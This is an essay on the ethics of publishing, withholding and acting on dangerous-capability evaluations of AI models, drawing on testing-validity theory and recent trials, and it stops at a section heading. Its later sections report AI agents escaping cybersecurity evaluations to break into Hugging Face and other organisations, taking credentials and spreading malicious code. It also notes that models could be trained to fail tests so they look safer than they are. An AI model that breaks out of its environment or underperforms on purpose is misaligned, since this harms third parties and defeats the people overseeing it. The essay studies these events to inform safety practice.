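# The ethics of publishing, withholding and acting on dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

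## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the decisions that follow them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. AI companies run many of these tests on their own models, and government institutes, nonprofits and specialist firms run others. Someone must then decide how much of the results to publish, and whether to release the model to the public, release it with restrictions or keep it inside the company.

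The decisions that follow a dangerous-capability evaluation carry moral weight because publishing a result may give an attacker ideas, while withholding it may leave people exposed to a risk they could have prepared for. This also raises the question of whether anyone can judge a test without knowing what its owner will do with the result. Answering it requires some understanding of how the tests work and who controls them.

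### Capability, propensity and red teaming

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued for testing models for harm on a very large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their scheme requires measuring both capability, which is what a model is able to do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has the chance. Carter Musheno, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, points out in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that dangerous capabilities and harmful propensities can easily occur separately. An obedient model may help a criminal carry out an attack, and a model with no dangerous skills may break rules while trying to be helpful.

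Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself misbehaves. A capability test therefore measures the worst case, and a high score does not show how likely the harm is.

Red teaming overlaps with this work. People or machines play the adversary and probe a model freely, looking for harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Typical methods are misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. An evaluation in the narrower sense has a fixed task and a scoring rule, so that evaluators can compare models. Testers often learn different things from the two methods. A red team may get a model to talk about chemical weapons but learn only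 that its safeguards are weak, because the model gives no more help than a library book would. In practice testers mix the two. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for instance, uses attacks from public red-teaming competitions in benchmarks that score how well each model's safeguards hold.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and issued a system card with it. A system card is a developer's report on a model, including the results of safety tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes one of its many tests, a "virology protocol uplift trial", in enough detail to follow step by step.

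A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a threat. Anthropic lists several in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One is that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic uses this description as a capability threshold, a level at which a developer has said it will add safeguards, restrict release or stop. A higher threshold covers novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

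Evaluators use a stand-in task to test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, because having them make one would be irresponsible. Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists without expertise in bioweapons to write an end-to-end laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders marked each protocol against a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would count the result as notable if the participants working with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

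The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools or further training. If the model refuses a request, testers don't learn what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. Anthropic therefore used a helpful-only model, a version without the usual refusals, and gave it search and research tools. It also had the model produce five protocols as an autonomous agent with a wider set of tools, to check whether the human participants had failed to use some of its ability. Testers can miss abilities without noticing. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could significantly improve its performance.

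In the trial, twelve participants worked with Mythos Preview, ten with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and six with the internet alone. Each had 16 hours. Comparing the groups measures uplift, which is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than with the means already available. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. Mythos Preview's five autonomous attempts averaged 4.0. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures.

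Any figure for uplift depends on what counts as "already available". Anthropic uses the tools of 2023 as the baseline in its biological and chemical evaluations. AI models were much less capable then, so help that last year's models already gave still counts as uplift. CSIS recommends comparing with the tools a particular actor already has. This comparison would usually give a smaller figure for someone with a recent public model on their laptop.

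The average of 4.3 failures is far above Anthropic's mark of 1.8, which looks reassuring, but the result is hard to interpret because the groups were small and conditions varied. Participants in an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, but they had four days to complete the task instead of three. The participants also had far more training than the people in the threat description. If PhD-level biologists could not finish the protocol, novices presumably could not either, but the model may help novices more. Several of the experts who red-teamed Mythos Preview reported that it helps most where the user knows least.

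People who can write a laboratory protocol may not be able to carry it out. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. It also cites a 153-participant laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, in which AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work.

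Other tests of the same threat pointed the other way from the uplift trial. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long automated virology tasks, both above the mark of 0.80 that Anthropic had set. The red-teaming experts gave it a median grade of 2 on an uplift scale from 0 to 4, and Anthropic treats a 2 as a meaningful signal of capability with known weapons. Anthropic concluded that it is hard to be confident whether the model passes the threshold. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, says more generally that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

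Under Anthropic's procedure, subject-matter experts document their findings, colleagues comment on them, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on what they imply for the company's risk assessment. Anthropic published the group sizes, the averages and its marks in the system card. Despite its doubt about the threshold, it also applied the safeguards, fitting the model with classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous biological requests and block them in real time.

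Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview from general release, but largely because of a different capability. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so the company gave access only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction.

### Who decides at each step

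In the virology trial, one company chose the threat, set the task, elicited the capability, ran the test, interpreted the score, reported it and acted on it. Outsiders contributed to some related tests. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biological capabilities, helped develop the automated virology tasks.

A government institute can take over most of the steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model for cyberattack skills and published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI had built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps; Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. AISI also interpreted the results itself. The network had no active defenders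 and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI then advised organisations on security updates and access controls, while the decision about release stayed with Anthropic.

Private evaluators depend more on the developer's goodwill, at least for access to a model before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes SecureBio's work on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days of testing, but SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment. A voluntary standard among evaluators holds that at least twenty business days are often necessary. Shevlane and colleagues imagined a stronger role for outsiders, in which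 a risky training run might need approval from an external auditor or a regulator. NPR found no law that requires developers to submit to outside evaluation.

The developer, then, usually takes the last steps, and it still has to decide what to do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, has a level called Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and execute a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it later concluded that the model had. The evidence included a chain of flaws that Astra had put together to gain full control of a hardened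 operating system, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks while it tightened security, then released the model with stronger protections, which it describes in its *Safety overview*.

Anthropic held back a model when its policy did not require it to, and OpenAI released one that had crossed a Critical threshold. Anthropic later took an intermediate course by offering a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted.

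Developers also write the thresholds and can change them. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons, that model and many others already gave "significant help". It expected to revise the wording to match what it had meant, and its *Risk Report* (2026) records that it had updated the threshold by August.

### Four hazards of testing

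Shevlane and colleagues list four hazards of conducting and reporting evaluations. Results, test datasets, elicitation techniques and specially trained models can spread dangerous capabilities to people who did not have them. Developers who see a competitor's results may rush their own releases and put less effort into safety. If developers train their models on the tests, by accident or on purpose, the models may look safe when they are not. A test can also do harm while it is running, as when OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026.

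Only some of these hazards depend on what people do with the results. A competitor has to see a score to react to it, but the intrusion at Hugging Face would have been the same even if OpenAI had deleted every score afterward.

### The separation claim

The separation claim is that one can judge an evaluation method separately from decisions to publish, withhold or act on its results. It has three versions, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

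(a) What a score means does not depend on what anyone does with the result.

(b) Whether it is permissible to run the test does not depend on what anyone does with the result.

(c) Whether the test is justified overall, with all its costs and benefits counted, does not depend on what anyone does with the result.

AISI's simulated network provides an example for the version about meaning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as Mythos Preview in AISI's first report. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, but OpenAI launched GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that sceptics cite that uneventful launch as a reason to be calmer about Mythos. For someone who holds (a), the two results are the same evidence of attacking skill, whatever each company did next.

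Shevlane and colleagues describe a test of GPT-4 in which the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small jobs. Someone who holds (b) thinks that whether the test was permissible depended on such things as the effect on the worker and the precautions in place, not on whether OpenAI changed its release plans because of it.

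The virology trial can illustrate overall justification if we change one fact. Suppose Anthropic had chosen its biological safeguards before the first participant began to write, and would have kept them whether the protocols averaged four critical failures or none. The trial would still have taken up to 16 hours of each participant's time and given them access to a model that would not refuse their requests. According to (c), it would have been just as justified as a trial whose result could have stopped the release.

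## Whether what a test measures can be judged apart from its use

Version (a) of the separation claim is that a score's meaning does not depend on how anyone uses it. Specialists in educational testing have debated a similar claim for decades, because schools and colleges use test scores to award diplomas, admit students and place children in special classes. Their central concept is validity, roughly how far the evidence supports what people take a score to mean, and they disagree about whether it also covers how people use the score.

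### Messick's unified view

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, thought that a test's validity could not be judged apart from its use. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he defined validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretations and the actions that people base on test scores. Psychologists had traditionally divided validity into separate types, such as whether the questions cover the subject and whether the scores predict some later outcome. Messick combined these into one concept and included the social consequences of testing in it.

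He named two main ways a score can mislead. A test may leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, which he called construct underrepresentation. Scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to that ability, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. For instance, if a test of subject knowledge uses difficult prose, weak readers will get low scores even if they know the subject.

Messick thought a bad outcome counts against a test's validity only if it comes from a flaw in the test. If weak readers lose a college place because of the test's difficult prose, the test is at fault. If accurate scores show that one group of students has learned less and a college treats that group harshly, the problem, in his view, is one of social policy. By the same rule, a company's bad decision to release a dangerous model after an accurate test does not make the test less valid. One can therefore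 accept both Messick's broad definition and much of version (a).

James Popham, another specialist in educational testing, objected to the definition itself in *Consequential Validity: Right Concern, Wrong Concept* (1997). He agreed that test makers and users should pay attention to the consequences of testing. But he thought validity should refer only to the accuracy of the inferences people draw from scores, and that adding consequences to the definition would confuse people who have to use the concept.

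### Cizek's two questions

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015), turned this objection into a fuller argument, which runs as follows.

1. Anyone who relies on a test needs to answer two questions: "What do these scores mean?" and "Should these scores be used for X?", where X is a specific use.
2. These questions need different evidence. Comparing a biology exam with the curriculum helps to show whether it measures biology. Deciding whether to require the exam for a diploma takes evidence about consequences, costs, alternatives and fairness.
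3. Strong evidence on one question cannot make up for weak evidence on the other. If the diploma requirement persuaded more students to stay in school, that would not show that the exam matched the biology curriculum.
4. Nobody has ever produced the single combined judgment that Messick's definition calls for.
5. Validating what a score means and justifying its use are therefore separate tasks, and nobody can combine them.

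Cizek borrows an analogy from William Mehrens, who imagined a man with a high reading on a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Whether the reading accurately indicates cancer is a separate issue from the consequences of whatever treatment follows, so a botched operation would not change what the reading had indicated.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, replies that Cizek is looking for the combined judgment in a single publication, when reaching it usually takes a programme of research. One of her examples is a National Research Council study of IQ tests in special education, which examined the tests together with the quality of the classes that children were sent to. Even if no such study existed, that would not show that one was impossible. Still, the second and third premises are enough to show that the two questions are distinct.

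Cizek doesn't claim that what a test measures is unrelated to whether its use is justified. He accepts that a test needs valid scores before anyone can justify using it, though valid scores are not enough. He also accepts that what happens after a test can occasionally reveal a mistake about what it measured. In an experiment he takes from the psychologist Robert Guion, men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line placed very close to them. The men did worse, partly because their longer arms had too little room. Their failure rate was evidence that the test had measured arm length as well as packing speed, but the women were still faster under those conditions.

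### Shepard's defence of including use

Shepard argues that a test's purpose should matter in evaluating it because it matters so much in designing it. Nobody can design a good reading test without knowing whether it is for comparing school systems or diagnosing one child's difficulties, because each purpose needs different questions. A test for placing pupils in classes also needs to be especially precise near the cut-off score.

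She applies this to Cizek's own list of evidence. He counts comparing a test with the curriculum as evidence about what its scores mean. But when a state is changing its curriculum, researchers must choose which version to compare the test with. They should choose the new one if the test will be used to measure progress towards the new standards, and the old one if it will be used to award diplomas to students taught under it. So even evidence about what scores mean depends partly on the test's intended use.

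Shepard is also concerned about how the public understands the word "valid". In 1972 a federal court in California stopped schools from using IQ tests to place Black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". Shepard thinks the test might have been a valid measure of intelligence in some other context, but it was not valid for deciding whether a child could benefit from a regular class. If experts now use "valid" in a narrower sense, she warns, parents and judges will still think it means that the test is fit for its purpose. Similarly, if an AI company describes an evaluation as validated, legislators could assume that this covers the decision to release the model.

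Her argument about design also applies to AI. In Anthropic's virology trial, twelve people worked with Claude Mythos Preview. That may have been enough people to show that their average was well above the threshold of 1.8 critical failures. If the average had been 1.9, the trial would probably have been too small to support a decision either way.

All of this concerns the use people intend when they design or interpret a test, whereas version (a) concerns what they do with the result afterward. Suppose Anthropic designs a trial to help it choose safeguards and then ignores the result. The intended use shaped the task, the mark and the number of participants, but ignoring the result does not change what the trial showed about the model. Shepard gives good reasons to ask what a test is for before interpreting its scores, but she does not show that a later decision can change what the scores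 meant.

### Consequences in AI measurement

Messick's ideas have entered AI research largely through social scientists and computer scientists who study measurement. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should measure AI systems the way social scientists measure contested concepts such as democracy or ideology. Researchers would write an explicit definition of the concept, build an instrument that fits the definition, apply the instrument, and examine whether the results are valid.

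Wallach and colleagues offer seven "lenses" for the last step. One is whether the results agree with those of other tests of the same thing, and another is whether they predict related events. A third, consequential validity, which Wallach and colleagues credit to Messick, covers how the measurement affects people. Their running example is a measure of the amount of text an AI system produces that demeans social groups. The people who label the text may burn out. A company that uses the measure to suppress demeaning text may also censor the system when it helps members of those groups write about their own lives.

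Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that this lens has a very different focus from the others. Censorship is a reason not to use the measure as a filter, but it does not show that anyone miscounted the demeaning text. Burnout could bear on both the measure's use and its accuracy, because exhausted people may label carelessly. If they do, Messick and Cizek could both count this consequence of the measurement as evidence about what its results mean.

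### The Virology Capabilities Test

A real test makes Cizek's two questions easier to keep apart. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well an AI model can help with problems in a virology laboratory. SecureBio, a nonprofit, describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Virologists with an average of almost six years' research experience contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

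SecureBio then gave expert virologists questions matched to the areas in which they considered themselves strongest, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their own sets of questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. Justen (2025) tested 27 models in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* and found that the top score on the text-only questions had risen more than fourfold between late 2022 and April 2025.

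An expert average of 22.1% looks strangely low, which the test's format may partly explain. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a person or model must identify every correct statement in a set of four to ten. The answer key also reflects what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse at finding this consensus than it had expected, while leading models are surprisingly good at it. In a few cases the models consistently disagreed with the key, which made SecureBio wonder how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

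A high score therefore has a fairly narrow meaning. It is good evidence that a model can give the troubleshooting advice that experienced virologists would agree on. SecureBio says that the test does not measure hazardousness as such, because it covers standard techniques that researchers use every day. SecureBio also left out some material that it judged too hazardous.

A low score can also mislead because it may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. On two related biology tests, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but did very well on those they answered. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, the score mixes the model's knowledge with its tendency to refuse, and the refusals add what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance.

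SecureBio also answers a question of Cizek's second kind by recommending that public models not give expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm, such as detailed protocols for culturing especially dangerous organisms. The scores support this recommendation only when combined with other claims, such as claims about who would use the advice and what legitimate researchers would lose. Someone could reject the recommendation and still accept that o3 scored 43.8% and outscored most of the experts.

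### Whether a high score means real uplift

When SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the test, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warned that public AI systems could turn amateurs into capable threat actors. This claim about uplift goes well beyond a model's ability to answer questions. It assumes an amateur will know what to ask, recognise a bad answer and be able to carry out a good one by hand.

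Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested these assumptions in a laboratory. Their paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reports the 153-participant trial that CSIS cites. The researchers recruited people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety classifiers switched off. The researchers chose these models partly for their scores on the VCT.

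The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). On growing cells alone, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, also not a significant difference. Participants with AI did get further, and a higher share of them than of the internet group completed each step for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

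Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Novices may also have failed to use the models effectively. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although most VCT questions include one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

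The trial is weak evidence that AI gives no uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers had also split the process into simplified tasks and supplied the laboratory, and they warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial used models from summer 2025.

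Novices do much better with AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave people with little biology experience up to 13 hours to work on problems from eight sets, including the VCT. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which fits the suggestion that novices in the laboratory trial were not getting the most out of the models.

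So a high VCT score is good evidence that a model can troubleshoot on paper, and some evidence that it would provide uplift on written tasks. It is much weaker evidence that a novice could make a virus, because the test leaves out the manual work, an omission Messick would call construct underrepresentation. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether OpenAI released o3, restricted it or deleted the scores, as we would expect if version (a) is right.

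### Published tests and later scores

The use of a test can still affect what it measures over time. If someone publishes the test's questions and answers, these may end up in the text that developers use to train new models, which AI researchers call contamination. A model can then repeat an answer it has seen without being able to work it out.

Publishing a test's answers can greatly raise scores without the models becoming more capable. Suppose a model can solve 25% of the questions on a test. A later model is no better at solving them but has memorised the answers to 20% of them. It gets those right, plus a quarter of the remaining 80%, which is another 20%, so it scores 40%. Anyone who compares the two scores will wrongly conclude that models have become much more capable.

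Messick described the same problem in people. A pupil who already knows the passage in a reading test, or a musician who has practised the piece in a sight-reading exam, gets a score that overstates the ability being tested. Zhang and colleagues saw this when a few participants in their study found questions from two public tests posted in full online, and they stopped collecting data on one of the tests early. The effect can be harder to spot in models. Wallach and colleagues cite research in which scores on mathematical tasks tracked how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data, which should not affect mathematical reasoning.

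Developers can also change what a score means without seeing the questions. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) connects Messick's concern with consequences to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, as when schools teach to the test. If regulators or customers reward low scores on the VCT, a developer could train its model to fail VCT-style questions while leaving most of its knowledge of virology intact. Unlike contamination, which makes a model look more capable than it is, this training would make the model look safer than it is.

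Version (a) still holds despite this problem if it is about a particular score on a particular date. Publishing the VCT questions tomorrow would not change what o3's score of 43.8% showed about o3. But people also use the test to compare models across years, and how they handle the test affects what later scores mean. The risk to those scores comes mainly from releasing the questions and answers, since a developer can publish a score without them.

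New questions can be hard to find. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk had quickly become saturated, with models scoring close to the maximum, and that the VCT was an exception. Losing one of the few tests that can still distinguish between strong models would be a serious setback.

### The pass mark and the cost of error

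Use also affects meaning when an evaluator turns a score into a verdict, such as "dangerous" or "not dangerous". Richard Rudner, an American philosopher, explained why in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

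Suppose that withholding a safe model does 10 units of harm, in lost benefits to its users, that releasing a dangerous one does 100, and that the right decisions do none. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected harm is 100*p* from releasing it and 10(1 − *p*) from withholding it. Withholding it is better when 100*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is greater than 10/110, about 9%.

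The probability of danger above which a model should be withheld depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose withholding a safe model would do 10 units of harm and releasing a dangerous one would do 100. It is then better to withhold the model if the probability of danger is above about 9%. This cut-off falls to about 1% if releasing a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm, and rises to about 33% if strong safeguards reduce that harm to 20. Evidence that puts the probability at 15% therefore justifies the verdict "too dangerous to release" when the harm would be 100, but supports release when the safeguards reduce it to 20.

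The PSA analogy has the same complication. Calling a blood test result "high" requires a cut-off, and doctors choose one partly by weighing missed cancers against unnecessary treatment. Anthropic's mark in the virology trial is also a cut-off. Moving it would not have changed the participants' average, but could have changed whether the result counted as notable. Wallach and colleagues make the related point that measurements used for high-stakes purposes need stronger evidence behind them.

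Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. One hypothesis may matter to many decisions, and a mistake will be more serious in some than in others, so no single cut-off would suit them all. On this view, an evaluator should report the 15% and leave the choice between 9% and 33% to whoever is responsible for the release.

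The laboratory trial shows the appeal of this. Its main result was that AI made no statistically significant difference. The usual test of significance mainly limits the risk of finding an effect that isn't there, but in a safety test, missing a real effect may be worse. From their pooled analysis, Hong and colleagues also estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps novices with a typical task of this kind. They chose the statistical model behind this figure after seeing how few people had succeeded, and the figure counts even a tiny benefit as help. Still, it is more useful than "no significant difference" to a government that worries most about missing a real danger.

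Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 15% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 15%, and must have decided that the evidence for this figure was strong enough. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it. This answer has some force, but it doesn't address the choices scientists make before they have a probability to report.

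Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, drew attention to those choices in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of her cases is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists looking at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as cancer tends to overstate the danger, and leaving them out tends to understate it. These judgements enter the data before anyone calculates a probability, so the person who uses the final figure cannot easily undo them.

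The laboratory trial involved such a choice. Twenty-five participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues counted them as failures in their main analysis, and the AI group's advantage in growing cells was not significant (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded against 62.5% of the internet group, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Both analyses are reasonable, and they answer slightly different questions. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, which made selective reporting harder, and they published both results.

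Publishing both lets readers apply their own view of which mistake is worse, so Jeffrey's division of labour can work quite well for a trial like this one. It is harder to apply when the evidence does not yield a probability. Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos Preview had crossed its threshold for known weapons, and nobody could compare that doubt with a cut-off of 9%. Someone at Anthropic had to decide how much doubt was acceptable, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be.

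## Harm done while a test is being run

Version (b) of the separation claim, which concerns permissibility, looks strongest when running a test wrongs someone before there is a result to use. Evaluators can harm outsiders or use people who never agreed to take part. Some tests also require them to create a more dangerous model to measure it, which exposes people to risk even if nothing goes wrong.

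### Outsiders harmed by cybersecurity tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on several models, with fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents driven mainly by a research model that the company never meant to release broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and obtained credentials, including some for its messaging platform. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

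Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, but it did not yet know whose models had attacked it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own evaluations on 20 July and announced this the next day.

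The damage was limited. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models. According to Elastic, a security software company, Hugging Face also found that the only customer content they accessed was solutions to cybersecurity tests, in five datasets. But the agents also reached other organisations, including the cloud company Modal Labs, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI later said that an agent had taken control of an application belonging to one of Modal's customers. According to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, the agents also used credentials they had found online to get into four accounts on four public services.

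None of these organisations had agreed to the test. Professional penetration testers, who break into computer systems to find their weaknesses, first get the owner's permission and agree on which systems they may attack. OpenAI's staff had not chosen Hugging Face as a target, so they did not knowingly break this rule. How much blame they deserve depends on what they could have foreseen.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI, by its own account, missed and failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. One team had noticed agents with forbidden internet access in late May. On 5 July, after agents had disrupted an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed the faults it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. The attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

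The choice of tasks made trouble more likely, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and an agent that cannot solve a task legitimately is more likely to try something else. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

OpenAI's best defence is that the people who handled the July problem did not know about the agents' unauthorised communication. This may excuse those people, but not the company, which was responsible for passing on the May warning. OpenAI also says that its late-August monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had improved that system using evidence from the incident, so the July version might have done worse, but OpenAI was not running any monitoring system on these evaluations. Most of the evidence about May comes from OpenAI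 because it asked the incident's outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to a later article in Fortune (2026).

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that responsibility is hard to assign when an autonomous agent does the hacking. One company may supply the model, another may build the tool around it, and a third may choose the target. This is a problem for commercial hacking tools but less of one here, because OpenAI trained the model, set the task and ran the test.

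On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The fault lay in the test setup, which evaluators can check before they start.

CSIS concludes from the recent failures that safe tests should not perfectly reproduce classified networks, military systems or real crises. Less realistic tests would protect outsiders better, but their scores would be weaker evidence of what a model could do in a real attack.

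### What a good purpose can justify

OpenAI says it runs these evaluations to learn what its models can do and to choose safeguards for them. That purpose seems relevant to whether it is permissible to run them, which is a problem for version (b).

Whether a risky activity is permissible depends partly on its purpose. An ambulance driver may speed through a city to get a patient to hospital, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, but may not speed to collect a pizza. If the hospital then neglects the patient, that does not show that the driver was wrong to hurry.

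The same holds for a test. OpenAI's plan to use its evaluations to choose safeguards counts in favour of running them, but what it did with the scores in August has no bearing on whether it was right to run the tests in July. So version (b) is plausible if it covers what people later do with a result, but not if it also covers what they intend to do with it.

A good purpose justifies only the risk that remains after reasonable precautions. An ambulance driver who sets off with a brake warning light on can't defend this by saying the patient needed help, at least if another ambulance is available. OpenAI could have delayed its evaluations until it understood the earlier warnings, or monitored the evaluations as it already monitored many of its training runs. It did neither, and the value of the results does little to excuse that.

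### People used as test subjects without their consent

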